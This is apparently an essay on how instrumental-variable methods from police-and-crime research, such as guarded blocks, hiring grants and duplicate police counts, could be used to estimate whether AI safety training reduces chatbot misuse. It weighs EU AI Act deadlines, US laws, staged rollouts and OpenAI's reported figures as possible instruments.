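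On 18 July 1994 a bomb destroyed the main Jewish centre in Buenos Aires and killed 85 people. A week later, Argentina's government ordered round-the-clock police protection for more than 270 Jewish and Muslim institutions. It chose these places because terrorists might attack them, so the increase in policing was not a response to ordinary crime.

Di Tella and Schargrodsky obtained records of car thefts on 876 city blocks in three neighbourhoods from April to December 1994. Guards protected Jewish institutions on 37 of the blocks. Car theft was a good outcome to measure because insurers required a police report. Victims in the city reported 87% of car thefts, compared with 29% of all crimes, so a change in reporting was unlikely to explain the results.

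After the guards arrived, the protected blocks averaged 0.081 fewer thefts a month than if they had followed the same trend as blocks more than two blocks away. The distant blocks averaged 0.108 thefts a month, so the guards appeared to reduce theft by 75%. Thefts one or two blocks from a guarded building didn't change significantly. When the two economists repeated the analysis as if the guards had arrived at the end of April, May or June, they found no effect, which suggests that thefts on the protected blocks weren't already falling.

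These estimates are a reduced form. The police kept the locations of their other officers secret, so the economists couldn't estimate a first stage and could only roughly estimate that the elasticity of crime with respect to police was between −0.17 and −0.33. A study of AI could have the same problem if everyone knew which developers a law covered but the developers kept secret how much safety training they did.

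Thieves who avoided the guards may have stolen cars elsewhere. If all the prevented thefts had moved to the adjacent blocks, each of those blocks would have had about 0.018 more thefts a month, and the study rejects an increase of that size. Some versions of the analysis found signs of an increase two blocks away, however, and the study couldn't measure whether thefts moved to the rest of the city.

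Donohue, Ho and Leahy (2013) reanalysed the data in a paper also called *Do Police Reduce Crime?*. They separated unprotected blocks within three blocks of a guarded building from those further away, and compared blocks in the same neighbourhood that had the same number of thefts in each month before the attack. Thefts rose by 0.061 a month on the nearby blocks relative to the distant ones, while the difference between protected and distant blocks was close to zero. They also found that the original result depended on Belgrano, the neighbourhood with the most theft. Without Belgrano, the original method gave a fall of about 0.05, which wasn't statistically significant.

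Thieves moving around the corner can't explain most of that rise, because the nearby blocks had about 13 extra thefts a month in the reanalysis, while the original estimate implies that the guards prevented only about 3 a month on all 37 protected blocks. Moving officers to guard duty may also have contributed. Police in one neighbourhood had to reassign more than a third of about 200 officers, although officials said they had brought in replacements. A ban on parking outside some institutions may also have moved cars to nearby streets.

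The reanalysis wasn't well suited to finding a deterrent effect either. Of the 21 protected blocks it could match, 15 had no recorded thefts before the attack, so thefts there couldn't fall. Donohue and colleagues judged that the data don't support firm conclusions.

AI researchers could use the economists' distinction between near and distant comparison groups. Suppose a law requires some chatbot developers to do more safety training. An exempt developer with a similar chatbot is "near", because users refused by the regulated chatbots can easily switch to it, while one that makes only a music generator is "distant". But misuse of a music generator is a poor guide to how much fraud the regulated chatbots would have been used for without the law. And since users can switch chatbots in seconds, whatever country the developers are in, it may be hard to find a distant developer whose products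 are misused in comparable ways.

### Federal hiring grants

A 1994 American law created the Community Oriented Policing Services (COPS) programme, which paid up to 75% of the cost of new officers for three years. In *COPS and crime*, Evans and Owens (2007) used the programme's hiring grants to study how additional police affect crime. They report that it had awarded almost $5 billion to hire 64,000 officers. Their estimated elasticity of murder with respect to police was −0.84, with a confidence interval from about −1.8 to +0.1.

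Police forces grew by fewer officers than the grants paid for. Brookings' *More Cops* reports Evans and Owens's finding that every 10 grant-funded officers added about seven to a force, because agencies spent less of their own money on hiring. A developer with a grant for safety training might also cut its own spending, so a researcher would need to measure all of the developer's safety training, not only what the grant paid for.

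Police departments had to apply for the grants, and they may have been more likely to apply when they expected crime to rise. *Safety in Police Numbers* (Weisburst, 2018) controlled for the decision to apply, using data from nearly 7,000 municipalities. A 10% increase in police reduced violent crime by 13%, an elasticity of −1.3. *More COPS, less crime* (Mello, 2019) used the programme's sudden expansion in 2009, when an economic recovery law raised its funding from less than $20 million to $1 billion. It compared changes in cities whose applications scored high enough to win a grant with changes in cities whose applications scored too low.

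An earmarked grant may be the easiest method in this literature to copy. A government or foundation could pay for safety training and compare developers that received the money with applicants that didn't. General funding would be a much worse instrument because developers could spend it on attracting users.

### Two counts of the same police

The FBI's records show 28,614 police officers in New York in 2003, compared with 37,240 the year before and 35,513 the year after. The city's own records show 36,700 for 2003, so the apparent loss of a quarter of the force was an error in the FBI's data. In *Are U.S. Cities Underpoliced?* (2018), Chalfin and McCrary compared the FBI's numbers with a separate Census Bureau count for 242 cities from 1960 to 2010. The two sources nearly agreed on how many officers a city had, but not on how much that number changed each year. A 10% increase in the Census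 count went with an increase of only 1.8% in the FBI count. The size of a police force usually changes slowly, so errors make up much of the recorded change.

They corrected for this by using one count as an instrument for the other. To see why it works, let *S* be the true change in police and *M* the change in crime, with

*M* = −*bS* + *u*

The two counts are *S*₁ = *S* + *e*₁ and *S*₂ = *S* + *e*₂, where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are errors. If *S* is unrelated to *u*, a plain regression of *M* on the first count gives

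slope = −*b* × var(*S*) / [var(*S*) + var(*e*₁)]

The error makes the denominator too large, so the slope is too close to zero. Using the second count as an instrument for the first gives

cov(*S*₂, *M*) / cov(*S*₂, *S*₁) = −*b* var(*S*) / var(*S*) = −*b*

This requires that the two errors are unrelated to each other, to the true change in police, and to the other causes of crime.

With the FBI count alone, Chalfin and McCrary's plain regressions gave elasticities of −0.20 for murder, −0.12 for violent crime and −0.06 for property crime. Using both counts gave −0.67, −0.34 and −0.17, about three times as large. For murder, the estimate was −0.89 with one count as the instrument and −0.57 with the other, a difference that chance could explain.

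| Study | Source of variation | Murder | Violent crime | Property crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levitt, as published | Elections | −3.05 (−4.8 to −1.3) | −1.39 (−2.5 to −0.3) | −0.38 (−2.0 to 1.2) |
| Levitt, corrected by McCrary | Elections | −3.03 (−7.0 to 0.9) | −0.79 (−2.0 to 0.4) | 0.00 (−0.7 to 0.7) |
| Evans and Owens | Hiring grants | −0.84 (−1.8 to 0.1) | | |
| Chalfin and McCrary | Two police counts | −0.67 (−1.1 to −0.2) | −0.34 (−0.5 to −0.2) | −0.17 (−0.3 to −0.1) |

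The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals. Chalfin and McCrary's are much narrower because they used most of the real variation in police numbers, while the other methods used only the part that came from elections or grants. But their method needs a stronger assumption, because a second count of police corrects measurement errors but not the bias from cities hiring police in response to crime. Chalfin and McCrary argue that this response matters less than economists had thought, because their estimates barely changed when they controlled for city budgets, the local economy, population and the spread of crack cocaine. These controls can't rule out unmeasured causes. If cities do hire when they expect more crime, the true effects are probably larger than the estimates.

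Two independent audits could serve the same purpose in a study of safety training. Suppose each percentage point added to the refusal rate prevents 0.3 misuses per 100,000 conversations. The true changes in refusal rates have a variance of 4, and each audit adds an error with a variance of 12. A regression on one audit gives −0.3 × 4/16 = −0.075, a quarter of the true effect. Using the second audit as an instrument for the first gives −0.3. But if both auditors use the same public prompts, and some developers have trained their models on those prompts, the audits' errors will be correlated. If their covariance is 4, the estimate is −0.3 × 4/(4 + 4) = −0.15.

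Correcting measurement errors could make the estimate worse if developers respond to misuse. For the responsive developers in the two-equation model, the true effect was −0.5, but a plain regression with perfect measurements gave +0.19. Random errors in measured effort would pull that slope toward zero, and using a second measure to correct them would bring it back to +0.19, further from the truth. The researcher would still need an outside change, such as a law or a grant, to estimate the effect of training.

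The studies of police mostly agree on the direction of the effect but not on its size. Chalfin and McCrary put elasticities from instrumental variables and similar methods at roughly −0.1 to −1, and Weisburst's estimate for violent crime falls outside that range. Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues later estimated in *Police Force Size and Civilian Race* (2020) that each additional officer prevents about 0.1 homicides.

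### Why elections would not work for AI safeguards

A developer might do more safety training before a national election, when a scandal would be especially damaging. But this instrument also affects misuse directly, because someone who wants to fake a candidate's voice or flood a network with invented voters has most to gain just before the vote. A mayoral election, by contrast, gives few burglars a reason to break into more houses.

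Suppose an election leads a developer to add 2 units of training, which prevent 6 misuses per 100,000 conversations, while the campaign prompts another 10. Misuse rises by 4, and dividing by 2 gives an estimate that each unit of training causes 2 misuses, when each unit actually prevents 3. Journalists and researchers also look harder for political misuse during a campaign, which would raise the recorded number further.

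Looking only at non-political misuse, such as malware, would avoid much of this problem. But a developer preparing for an election would probably train its model to refuse political deception, so training against malware might hardly change. It might even decrease if the same staff did both.

Election dates are a problem too. Levitt could compare cities that were voting with cities that weren't, because they held elections in different years. An American presidential election happens on the same day for every developer with American users, so a researcher couldn't separate its effect from anything else that affected all developers that month. Elections in different countries would provide more dates, but a developer that offers the same model everywhere can't retrain it for just one country.

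Even with a better-timed instrument, a study of AI developers would cover far fewer organisations than Levitt's study of police. Levitt had 59 cities and more than 1,100 observations for each type of crime, and his corrected estimates still couldn't show whether police reduced crime. Weekly data on 10 AI developers would reach 1,100 rows in a little over two years, but it would still reflect the decisions of only 10 companies.

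## Regulatory deadlines as instruments

Unlike an American election, a legal deadline can apply to some AI developers and not others, so a researcher can compare the two groups around the date. But legislators did not write any of the current AI deadlines solely to increase safety training, and they added at least one in response to misuse.

### Exposure multiplied by time

A deadline's date alone isn't enough to serve as an instrument, because other things change around the same time. The EU's first duties for AI models began on 2 August 2025. On 5 August OpenAI released two models that anyone could download, and on 7 August it released GPT-5. Comparing misuse in July and September would mix any effect of the law with the effects of the new models, their new users and the press coverage. Month fixed effects would remove these shared changes, but they would also remove the variation from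 the deadline, because an indicator for "after 2 August" has the same value for every developer in a given month.

The researcher needs a measure of how strongly the rule affects each developer. Let *E*ᵢ be the exposure of developer *i*, such as the share of its users who live in the EU, and let *Post*ₜ be 1 from the deadline onwards and 0 before it. The instrument is *E*ᵢ × *Post*ₜ. The researcher has to use each developer's exposure from before anyone proposed the rule, because developers can change their exposure in response. Otherwise, a company that leaves the EU to avoid the rule would have an exposure of zero and look exempt.

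The first stage and the reduced form are then

*S*ᵢₜ = *α*ᵢ + *λ*ₜ + *π*(*E*ᵢ × *Post*ₜ) + *e*ᵢₜ

*M*ᵢₜ = *μ*ᵢ + *τ*ₜ + *ρ*(*E*ᵢ × *Post*ₜ) + *w*ᵢₜ

Here *α*ᵢ and *μ*ᵢ are developer effects, *λ*ₜ and *τ*ₜ are period effects, and *e*ᵢₜ and *w*ᵢₜ are residuals. The estimated effect of safety effort on misuse is *ρ*/*π*.

In this invented example, each percentage point increase in the refusal rate prevents 0.3 misuses per 100,000 conversations. A new jailbreak also spreads around the deadline and adds 2 misuses per 100,000 conversations at each developer.

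| | Developer A | Developer B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users in the EU | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| Change in refusal rate | +9 points | +3 points | +6 points |
| Change in misuse per 100,000 | −0.7 | +1.1 | −1.8 |

Comparing A alone before and after the deadline gives −0.7/9, or about −0.08 per point, a quarter of the true effect. The same comparison for B makes training appear to cause misuse. Subtracting B's changes from A's gives −1.8/6 = −0.3, the true effect. In the regressions, *π* is 6/0.3 = 20 and *ρ* is −1.8/0.3 = −6, so *ρ*/*π* is also −0.3.

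This works only if A and B would have followed parallel trends without the rule, meaning that refusals and misuse would have changed by the same amounts at both. Suppose the jailbreak works best in English and A has more users who write in other languages, so the jailbreak adds 2 misuses at B and 1 at A. The difference in misuse becomes −2.8 and the estimate −0.47, which overstates the benefit of training by more than half.

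Researchers usually check for parallel trends by replacing *Post*ₜ with a separate indicator for each month. Before the proposal, exposure should make no difference to how refusals and misuse change. It may make a difference between the proposal and the deadline, because developers prepare. With data on about ten developers, the monthly estimates would be so noisy that researchers could miss quite large differences in trend.

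### The AI Act's dates and duties

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It applies to companies that offer AI systems or general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. An American developer with European customers therefore cannot serve as an exempt comparison. The Act's rules start on different dates. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed some of these dates in July 2026.

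| Date | What starts | Connection with safety training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models | Providers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties, and transparency rules for chatbots and AI-made media | Fines may make developers do work they had put off |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems for intimate deepfakes and child sexual abuse material, and marking of output from older generative systems | Refusal training is one of several accepted safeguards |
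| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses such as hiring and credit scoring | Little for chatbot refusals |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | Little for chatbot refusals |

The EU's AI Act requires all providers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training material. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also deal with dangers such as cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A researcher could use this threshold as the measure of exposure, but models above it are also more capable and more popular, so their misuse would probably have followed a different trend even without the extra duties.

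The share of users in Europe isn't ideal either. The duties are the same for a company with 10% of its users there as for one with 40%, and both might do identical retraining. The first stage would then be zero even if the law had changed both companies a great deal. The share is also hard to measure early enough. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, and Parliament and the Council added the chapter on general-purpose models later (European Parliamentary Research Service, *AI Act*, 2025). ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022, so it had no European users in 2021. A company's earlier European revenue might work instead, but several of today's developers had none.

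Signing the EU's code of practice for AI models would be a worse measure of exposure, because each company chose whether to sign. Meta refused in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Those choices may reflect the same commercial pressure that the instrument should be unrelated to.

Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, so a researcher could compare a developer's older and newer models. Developers could have exploited this rule by releasing a model just before the cutoff, and an unusual number of releases in July 2025 would suggest that some did. GPT-5 came out five days after the cutoff, so it doesn't qualify for the extension. Enforcement begins a year after the duties do, so a researcher could also test whether developers complied before they could be fined. If refusal rates rose at exposed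 developers in 2025 and didn't move in 2026, the threat of fines added little, and the 2026 date would not work as an instrument.

Several rules sometimes take effect on the same date. In August 2026, rules began to require that chatbot users be told they were talking to an AI and that deepfakes be labeled. In December 2026, the new prohibition took effect on the same day as the deadline for marking the output of older generative systems. Machine-readable marks may make AI-generated pictures easier to trace, which could discourage some users and raise the number of recorded cases without any change in safety training.

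### Late standards and the postponed rules

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products. The amending regulation postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, the Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies in 2023 to deliver by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. Delays in writing standards, such as the one on quality management, have no obvious connection with how many people try to misuse chatbots, for example by asking for malware.

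Late standards were not the only reason for the delay. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes that the change came amid talk of "burden reduction" and European competitiveness, and argues that it mainly bought the EU time. If lawmakers agreed to the delay partly because companies wanted to release products sooner, the new dates are related to deployment pressure. The European Parliament's *Report on the proposal for a regulation* (2026) lists Google, Microsoft, IBM and Mistral among the organisations whose input its lead members used. The list covers the whole report, so it doesn't show who asked for the delay.

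The larger obstacle is the first stage. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software for sorting job applications, scoring exams and assisting surgery as examples of high-risk AI. A general chatbot doesn't become high-risk because someone might ask it for help with fraud. The postponement may have changed how much a recruitment company tests its software, but it probably didn't change how often chatbots refuse harmful requests.

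The high-risk rules would be more useful for studying automation. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose regulatory mandates as instruments for how far an AI system acts without human review. They write the expected loss from a decision as

probability of failure × probability that a failure causes harm × average severity of the harm

The second term depends on the level of automation. Their first stage would predict automation from a mandate, and the second would relate predicted automation to harm. As instruments, they propose laws that require automation for certain decisions, the arrival of cloud services in a new jurisdiction, and shocks to the cost of switching systems. They have not estimated anything with this design.

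The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would lower automation. It also sets standards for data and accuracy, which may make failures rarer and so violate the exclusion restriction. In an invented example by Srivastava and Sah, a lender makes 1,000 decisions a month, and 3% of them involve a failure. Human review cuts the share of failures that cause harm from 85% to 15%, which reduces harmful cases from 25.5 to 4.5 a month. If the law also lowered the failure rate to 2%, harmful cases would fall to 3, and a researcher would wrongly credit human review with the extra reduction of 1.5.

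### A prohibition that followed the Grok episode

The ban that began on 2 December 2026 is the EU rule closest to the misuse of chatbots and image generators. It covers child sexual abuse material, as well as realistic images, video or audio, made without consent, of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of that person in sexually explicit activity. Providers break the law if their system is meant to produce such material, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and they lack reasonable safeguards.

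Judging by the legislative record, the Grok episode brought the ban into this law. The Commission's proposal of 19 November 2025 didn't contain it. The European Parliament's report prints the proposal beside the members' amendments, and the passage on "nudification" appears only in the amendments, marked as new. Parliament announced its push for a ban in mid-January, during the Grok controversy (Eunews, 2026). Two committees voted for the amended text by 101 to 9 on 18 March, and the full Parliament did so by 569 to 45 on 26 March, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

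Journalists who covered the negotiations also linked the ban to Grok. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) called the ban "direct fallout from the Grok scandal" and credited a coalition of 57 members of Parliament. Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules* made the same link after negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had studied Grok's images in January, is on Parliament's list of organisations that gave input.

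The final law doesn't name Grok. It refers to the widespread use of systems that make such material, and nudification apps existed long before the feature on X, so Parliament might have banned them eventually without the scandal. Grok explains why the ban was in the 2026 bill, but the exact start date depended partly on the schedule of a bill already under way. Lawmakers needed the postponement in force before the old high-risk deadline of 2 August, and they set the ban to start four months after that deadline, on 2 December.

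This doesn't make the date a good instrument, because the developers most exposed to the ban include the one whose misuse had just surged. Suppose misuse at exposed developers fell from 60 per 100,000 conversations in January to 20 in November, and would have fallen to 10 by the next spring without any law. Comparing January with the spring would then count a fall of 50 as an effect of the ban when the ban didn't cause it. Starting the comparison in November would reduce the error to 10, but by then developers were already preparing for the ban.

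The January estimates of sexualised images included people in underwear and swimwear, but the European Union regulation doesn't ban partly nude pictures that don't reveal intimate parts. Many of the images that prompted the ban would probably be legal under it. A researcher measuring the outcome should therefore audit refusals of requests for prohibited images separately from refusals of requests for images of people in bikinis. The ban had applied for only three days by 5 December 2026, which is too short to estimate its effect.

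### Two American laws

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. New Californian laws usually take effect on 1 January, so the date itself was not a response to misuse. The law as enacted covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties and must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. All covered developers must publish reports on new models and tell the state about critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days.

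SB 53 doesn't require a minimum refusal rate, and the catastrophic risks it covers involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. A developer could comply without changing how its model responds to requests for sexual images or help with fraud. Any first-stage effect of the law on refusals would most likely appear in subjects such as biological weapons, where successful misuse is too rare to use as the outcome.

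The date also fell in the middle of the surge on X. xAI is very likely one of the covered developers, so comparing covered and exempt companies before and after 1 January would wrongly attribute the Grok episode to the law. If SB 53 prevented 3 misuses per 100,000 at each of five covered developers, and one of them had an unrelated surge of 40 per 100,000, average misuse among the five would rise by 5 per 100,000. The parallel-trends assumption would fail even though the timing of the law was independent of misuse.

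The TAKE IT DOWN Act is an American federal law against publishing intimate images without consent, whether real or AI-made. President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. The criminal offence applied immediately, but online platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a system for removing reported images within 48 hours. Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) write in *It Takes a Forum* that high-profile cases of abuse largely shaped recent laws of this kind, including this one. But the law fixed the platforms' deadline a year in advance, so misuse in the spring of 2026 couldn't have affected it.

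Neither date is likely to have a strong first stage, because the Act regulates people who publish images and platforms that host them. A company that only develops models has no new duty to give them safety training. X is an exception because the same group of companies makes Grok and hosts its pictures, but X can comply by removing the pictures. Removal may limit the harm to a picture's victim, but a study that counted harmful outputs would still include the picture because Grok made it.

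### Other routes from a deadline to misuse

A deadline can fail the exclusion restriction even if its timing is unrelated to misuse, because a law rarely changes only safety training.

A law may reduce misuse by frightening users. The EU's ban covers the "use" of an AI system, but the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so the ban itself gives most private users little to fear. Medeiros and colleagues studied 282,154 comments on 4chan and 78,308 posts and comments on Reddit from June to November 2025. Many members of these communities knew about the laws but were unconcerned. This is weak evidence against deterrence in general, since anyone who had stopped out of fear would no longer be posting, and the casual users who joined in on X may be easier to scare. A better test would use an old model version that some business customers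 keep using after the deadline. Its training doesn't change, so if harmful requests to it fell more among the customers and users covered by the law than among others, deterrence would be a likely explanation.

Reporting duties can raise recorded misuse, so a researcher should measure misuse with random samples of conversations rather than the incident reports that the law produces.

Filters and account bans are a more serious problem because the law encourages developers to use them. The European Union regulation lists refusal training alongside data cleaning, output filters, usage restrictions and systems for detecting abuse, so a company could comply without any safety training. Audits with filters off and a dated log of changes would help separate the effects of these safeguards. But if a company introduced them all in the same week, the log wouldn't show how much each one reduced misuse,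 and the researcher could report only the effect of the whole package.

Developers that release their models for anyone to download might provide a cleaner test. They can't filter how people use the copies or ban users, so they would have to comply mainly by changing the model itself, through safety training or by cleaning its training data. But data on how people use these copies are scarce, and users can undo the safety training. A company that hosts such a model could supply usage data, if it added no filters of its own.

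A developer may also withdraw the feature that is being misused. If there are 10 misuses per 100,000 conversations and 8 of them involve photo editing, removing photo editing prevents up to 8 with no new training. The dataset should therefore record which features were available in each country each week. A researcher could repeat the analysis for features that stayed available, but those may be the easiest to make safe. Developers that leave a market should remain in the main analysis with their original exposure, because dropping them would leave only those that found the rule easiest to meet.

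Early compliance weakens the instrument but does not bias the estimate, provided that misuse responds as soon as the training changes. Suppose a rule eventually adds 6 points to the refusal rate and prevents 1.8 misuses per 100,000, but half of this happens midway through the year before the deadline. The average for that year then includes 1.5 of the points and 0.45 of the prevented misuses. This shrinks the measured first stage to 4.5 and the reduced form to −1.35, but their ratio is still −0.3. The estimate would be biased if developers trained their models before the deadline and released them after it, or if users rushed to make images before a ban. Recording effort from the day a retrained model reaches users solves the first problem, and daily counts of requests would reveal a rush.

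Finally, a law may leave no comparison group. If a developer offers the same model worldwide, comparing its European and Brazilian users would show no difference, even if a European rule had halved misuse in both places. If the developer restricts a feature only in Europe, the comparison measures the effect of restricting access, not of safety training. Comparing developers also fails if every company has the same exposure, because *E*ᵢ × *Post*ₜ is then a multiple of *Post*ₜ and the period effects absorb it.

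One solution is to compare categories of harm within the same developer. Let *k* stand for a category, and let *C*ₖ be 1 if the law prohibits it and 0 if it doesn't. The reduced form becomes

*M*ᵢₖₜ = *μ*ᵢₖ + *τ*ᵢₜ + *ρ*(*C*ₖ × *Post*ₜ) + *w*ᵢₖₜ

*τ*ᵢₜ gives each developer its own effect in each month, which removes anything that raises or lowers all misuse of its models equally, such as a rush of new users. The first stage would compare refusals of prohibited and permitted requests in the same way. This design assumes that both categories would otherwise have followed the same trend, and a craze for undressing people in photographs would violate that assumption. Training against prohibited images may also make the model refuse requests for similar permitted ones, and frustrated users may ask for swimwear instead of nudity. The comparison category should be different enough to avoid these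 effects but similar enough to follow the same trend, and there may be no category that meets both conditions.

### Deepfake forums and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

The closest existing study compares categories in this way, but on forums rather than within AI models. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025) looked at activity around two events in 2025. The House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 28 April, and MrDeepfakes, a large site for sexual deepfakes, closed a week later after losing a service provider. They collected 48 weeks of posts from 4chan and two forums they didn't name.

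They used synthetic controls, a method for cases where no single comparison group is similar enough. For each deepfake section of a forum, they built an average of sections for other kinds of pornography, weighted to track the deepfake section closely before the events. The gap that opened afterwards is the estimated effect. They repeated the procedure for each comparison section as if the law had targeted that one, and checked whether the real gap was unusually large. If a section ranks first out of 27, the *p*-value is 1/27, or 0.037.

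| Section | Weekly change relative to synthetic control | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Forum A, deepfakes: posts | +737 | 0.037 |
| Forum A, deepfakes: new contributors | +111 | 0.037 |
| Forum B, AI-generated: posts | +103 | 0.020 |
| Forum B, AI-generated: new contributors | +11 | 0.018 |
| Forum B, fakes: posts | +17 | 0.535 |
| Forum B, celebrities: posts | −65 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, adult requests: posts | +3,294 | 0.100 |

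Activity rose or showed no clear change, so the events evidently didn't suppress deepfakes on the remaining sites. The result for 4chan is the largest but not the most reliable, because there were too few usable comparison sections for a *p*-value below 0.100 and the site had been offline from 14 to 25 April, just before the House vote. In a random sample of 1,000 opening posts from 4chan's request section, 86% asked for a sexual deepfake.

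It is less clear that the events caused the increases. On forum A, activity began to diverge from the synthetic control in mid-March, six weeks before the vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro moved the start of the analysis back to 16 March, a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act, and found a similar average gap of 763 posts a week. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether users were anticipating the American law or reacting to the British one. They also can't separate the effect of the House vote from that of the closure of MrDeepfakes.

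Users who moved from MrDeepfakes probably explain only part of the rise. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts over about seven years in an earlier count, or roughly 134 a week, while forum A alone gained 737 a week. MrDeepfakes may have been much busier near the end, but better and cheaper AI tools could also plausibly have increased AI-made pornography relative to other kinds without any change in the law. Synthetic controls account for growth across a whole forum but not for growth specific to its AI section.

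The study estimates a reduced form with no first stage. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro measured posts and contributors, not how any developer trained its models, and the Act didn't require developers to change that training. The tools that forum members use often have no safety training to strengthen. Medeiros and colleagues found 4chan users sharing 156 add-on files that adapt image models to imitate 141 female celebrities, and Reddit users linking to 54 commercial nudification apps, whose makers design them to fulfil requests for nude images.

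If the Act left training unchanged, it couldn't have reduced misuse through training, however effective training is, so the lack of a fall on these forums isn't evidence that safety training fails. A valid instrument with no effect on training should also have no effect on misuse. If the Act and the closure did cause the increases, they did so by another route, such as moving users between sites, and using them as instruments for safety training would violate the exclusion restriction.

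## Instruments from rollouts, thresholds and accidents inside developers

Events inside a company, as well as laws that apply to all of it, affect which model answers a given user. Developers release new versions to some users before others, block requests whose risk scores pass a cutoff, make mistakes in training, and send traffic to another model when their servers are full. Any of these could be an instrument if it changes how much safety training the answering model has had, for reasons unrelated to what users are trying to do. For each one, a researcher needs to know what it shifts, why its timing or assignment might be unrelated to misuse, what else it changes, and who holds the data, which is usually the developer.

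### Staged rollouts

In 2023 the petition site Change.org introduced an AI tool that drafts petitions. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada got full access on 2 October, about eleven weeks before users in Australia. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) used this delay as a natural experiment in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*. They checked that petitions in the four countries had followed parallel trends beforehand, and confirmed the launch dates with Change.org. Access to the tool made the median petition 54 words (49%) longer, but didn't significantly change the share of petitions that received a comment within 30 days.

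A developer could create the same kind of evidence by releasing a more heavily safety-trained version of a model to different users at different times. The instrument would be whether a user has received the new version yet. Suppose the new version raises the refusal rate for harmful requests by 10 percentage points, and misuse falls by 3 cases per 100,000 conversations among early users relative to those still waiting. The estimated effect is then 0.3 fewer cases per 100,000 conversations for each percentage point increase in the refusal rate.

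New versions are usually also more capable, which violates the exclusion restriction. If better programming skills attract people who want malware, and these people add 1 misuse per 100,000, misuse falls by only 2 and the estimate is −0.2. As with training and filtering, separating the two effects would require several rollouts that changed refusals and capability in different ratios. Without such rollouts, the versions must differ only in safety training.

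Safety changes that don't affect ordinary answers seem possible. In 2026 OpenAI compared ChatGPT's responses with and without "safety summaries", a safeguard against risks that become clear only over time. It reported that responses in everyday chats were broadly comparable and that users had no meaningful preference. The test covered only one safeguard, which may not have involved retraining the model, but a developer could check a retrained version the same way.

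The order of the rollout can also bias the estimate. If paying subscribers get the new version first and a craze for undressing people in photographs then spreads among free users, the new version will look more effective than it is. Randomizing the order would solve this and make the rollout an experiment. Even then, someone who gets more refusals might move their misuse to a second account that still has the old version, which would exaggerate the effect.

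Outsiders can rarely reconstruct a rollout. Corpus and colleagues left out 26 weeks when Change.org was testing its tool on some users, because they didn't know which users had it. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), a study of programmers who adopted the coding tool Claude Code, lists regional rollouts, price changes and eligibility cutoffs as outside variation it still lacks. Of these, only a rollout could change which safety training a user encounters, since prices and eligibility affect who uses the tool.

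### OpenAI's figures on sensitive conversations

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. The company estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that the updated model's responses fell short of OpenAI's guidelines 65% to 80% less often than those of the 15 August version.

| Subject of conversation | Estimated fall in real use | Failures in automated tests | Fall relative to GPT-4o, rated by experts |
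|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 73% to 8% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 23% to 9% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | About 80% | 50% to 3% | 42% |

The columns can't be compared directly. The experts used an older model, GPT-4o, as their baseline. The automated tests contain unusually hard cases, and according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built the tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases its existing models handled badly. Choosing cases this way favours a new version. Suppose an old and a new model each fail 20 of 100 prompts, with no overlap. On a test made only of the old model's failures, the failure rate drops from 100% to zero, although the two models are equally safe.

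The estimates from real use avoid that problem, but OpenAI changed other things around the same time. It expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks, and began sending sensitive conversations to safer models. OpenAI announced the rerouting, along with parental controls, on 2 September in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). By 28 September, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, had confirmed that tests had started, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025).

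To see how much rerouting could matter, suppose the August model fails in 20% of sensitive conversations and OpenAI then sends half of them to a model that fails in 4%. The overall failure rate drops to 12% without any retraining. If OpenAI also retrains the default model so that it fails in 10%, the overall rate drops to 7%. That is a total reduction of 65%, whereas retraining alone would have reduced the rate by 50%. OpenAI doesn't say whether its estimates include rerouted messages. For self-harm, it credits the reduction to the improved model and additional safeguards together.

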